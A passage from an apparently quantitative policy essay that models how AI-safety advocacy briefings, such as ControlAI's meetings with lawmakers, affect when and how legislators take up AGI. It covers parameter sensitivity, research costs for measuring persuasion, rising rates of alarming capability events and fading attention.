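| Harm of racing relative to good of restraint, H/B | 3 to 1/3 | Assumed | −1.0 to 1.7 |
| Advocacy rate, a | 0.02 to 0.05 | Partly measured | 0.7 to 1.7 |
| Baseline rate, b | 0.4 to 0.02 | Partly inferred | 0.4 to 1.3 |

The 60% comes from the earlier example of a government that usually chooses to race. The 5% assumes that new recruits resemble ControlAI's signatories. No plausible value of a or b changes the sign of the result, but plausible values of q or H/B can. The share that takes a race framing affects the result most, and researchers could find it out.

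A researcher could make a first attempt by comparing what each of ControlAI's 279 briefed lawmakers said in public before and after the briefing. At a guess of two hours per lawmaker, this would take 558 hours, or only about 14 weeks. Estimating a q of about one third to within ten percentage points requires around 85 lawmakers whose attention increased, so 279 should be enough if attention increased for at least three in ten of them. Some of the lawmakers will have said nothing in public, so the researcher would probably need to interview them too.

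This wouldn't show how many lawmakers would have ended up wanting to race without a briefing. A randomized trial would, but it would take longer and require the extra work of the coding. If the result is 60%, the group should rewrite its message or stop, while if it is 5%, the group should hire more people.

Learning more about b would cost even less. The language-model survey of Congress costs about $300 to run, so for about $600 someone could score members' statements from before and after Coxon's post with the same method. That would show how many members started talking about AGI that week and which framing they chose, although people who respond to an insider's alarm may differ from those who respond to a campaigner. A survey can't measure H/B, because it depends on how likely someone thinks a race is to end in catastrophe, and careful people can disagree about that after reading the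 same evidence.

### When the simple model fails

Constant rates are the least realistic assumption. Capability events have become more frequent and more alarming, so b is probably rising. Suppose that b for backbenchers starts at 0.1 and doubles every year, while a stays at 0.03. The average wait without advocacy then falls from ten years to 2.5, and advocacy shortens it by about six weeks instead of 2.3 years. An advocate who believes that AI is progressing very fast should therefore expect to have little effect on when legislators notice it, though what they conclude could still matter a good deal.

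The causes may not be independent either. Some lawmakers may be persuaded only because a briefing prepared them for an event, or because an event made them take a briefing seriously. When Coxon's post appeared, Ted Lieu already had his kill switch bill to offer colleagues. If such combinations add another 0.05 a year, the gain for backbenchers within five years rises from three months to almost eight. But ControlAI's signing rate already includes some of this effect, so the same briefings might persuade fewer lawmakers in a year with few such events.

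The senior Democrat on one congressional committee told Solender anonymously that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility. For a listener like this one, each dramatic warning may make the next one less effective.

The formula also assumes that people who notice AGI keep paying attention to it. A week after Coxon's post, Republican senators barely discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch, according to Roll Call, and many Democrats were already talking about what they would do in 2027. Others were still pursuing the issue two months later. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports a demand for a ban. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reports that a Plaid Cymru MP in Britain was preparing to lead that debate in November.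 These are the people one would expect to persist, so they don't show whether the dozens who spoke up in September stayed interested.

If attention fades at a yearly rate d, an audience pays attention for a share b/(b + d) of the time without advocacy and (a + b)/(a + b + d) with it. If attention lasts a year on average (d = 1), advocacy in the middle case adds about nine days of attention a year for each backbencher and six for the US executive. For the executive, five years of this would roughly match the single month in the first table, except that advocates would have to keep working to sustain the gain.

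Institutions could slow the fading. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, and the sceptical Democrat supported it because it could "do that work for me". A committee with its own staff would keep following AI after most members had lost interest. An advocate who helps create one might achieve more than the arrival model can represent.

Finally, advocacy may influence governments through the labs, which complicates the estimate. For a single campaign group, Coxon's warning and Amodei's essays both belong in b. This is less clear for the safety movement as a whole, because some of the worried people it sends to the labs later speak out.

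lgonza reports that ControlAI staff, working the equivalent of 1.2 full-time jobs, met 18 members of Congress in about nine months, or about 24 a year. If they persuaded members as often as their colleagues in Britain did, they would win over about 12 a year. Perhaps 36 members shifted in the week after Coxon's post, though calling for action during a panic is a smaller commitment than signing a statement about extinction. On these rough numbers, the movement would win over as many members as those briefings would if it raised the yearly chance of such a warning by about 33 percentage points.

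Suppose instead that half of all such warnings would stop if the movement ended. The baseline rate for backbenchers without advocacy would then be 0.065 rather than 0.1, and the gain within five years would be seven months rather than three. The effect would take time to appear, because the people who will warn from inside the labs next year already work there.
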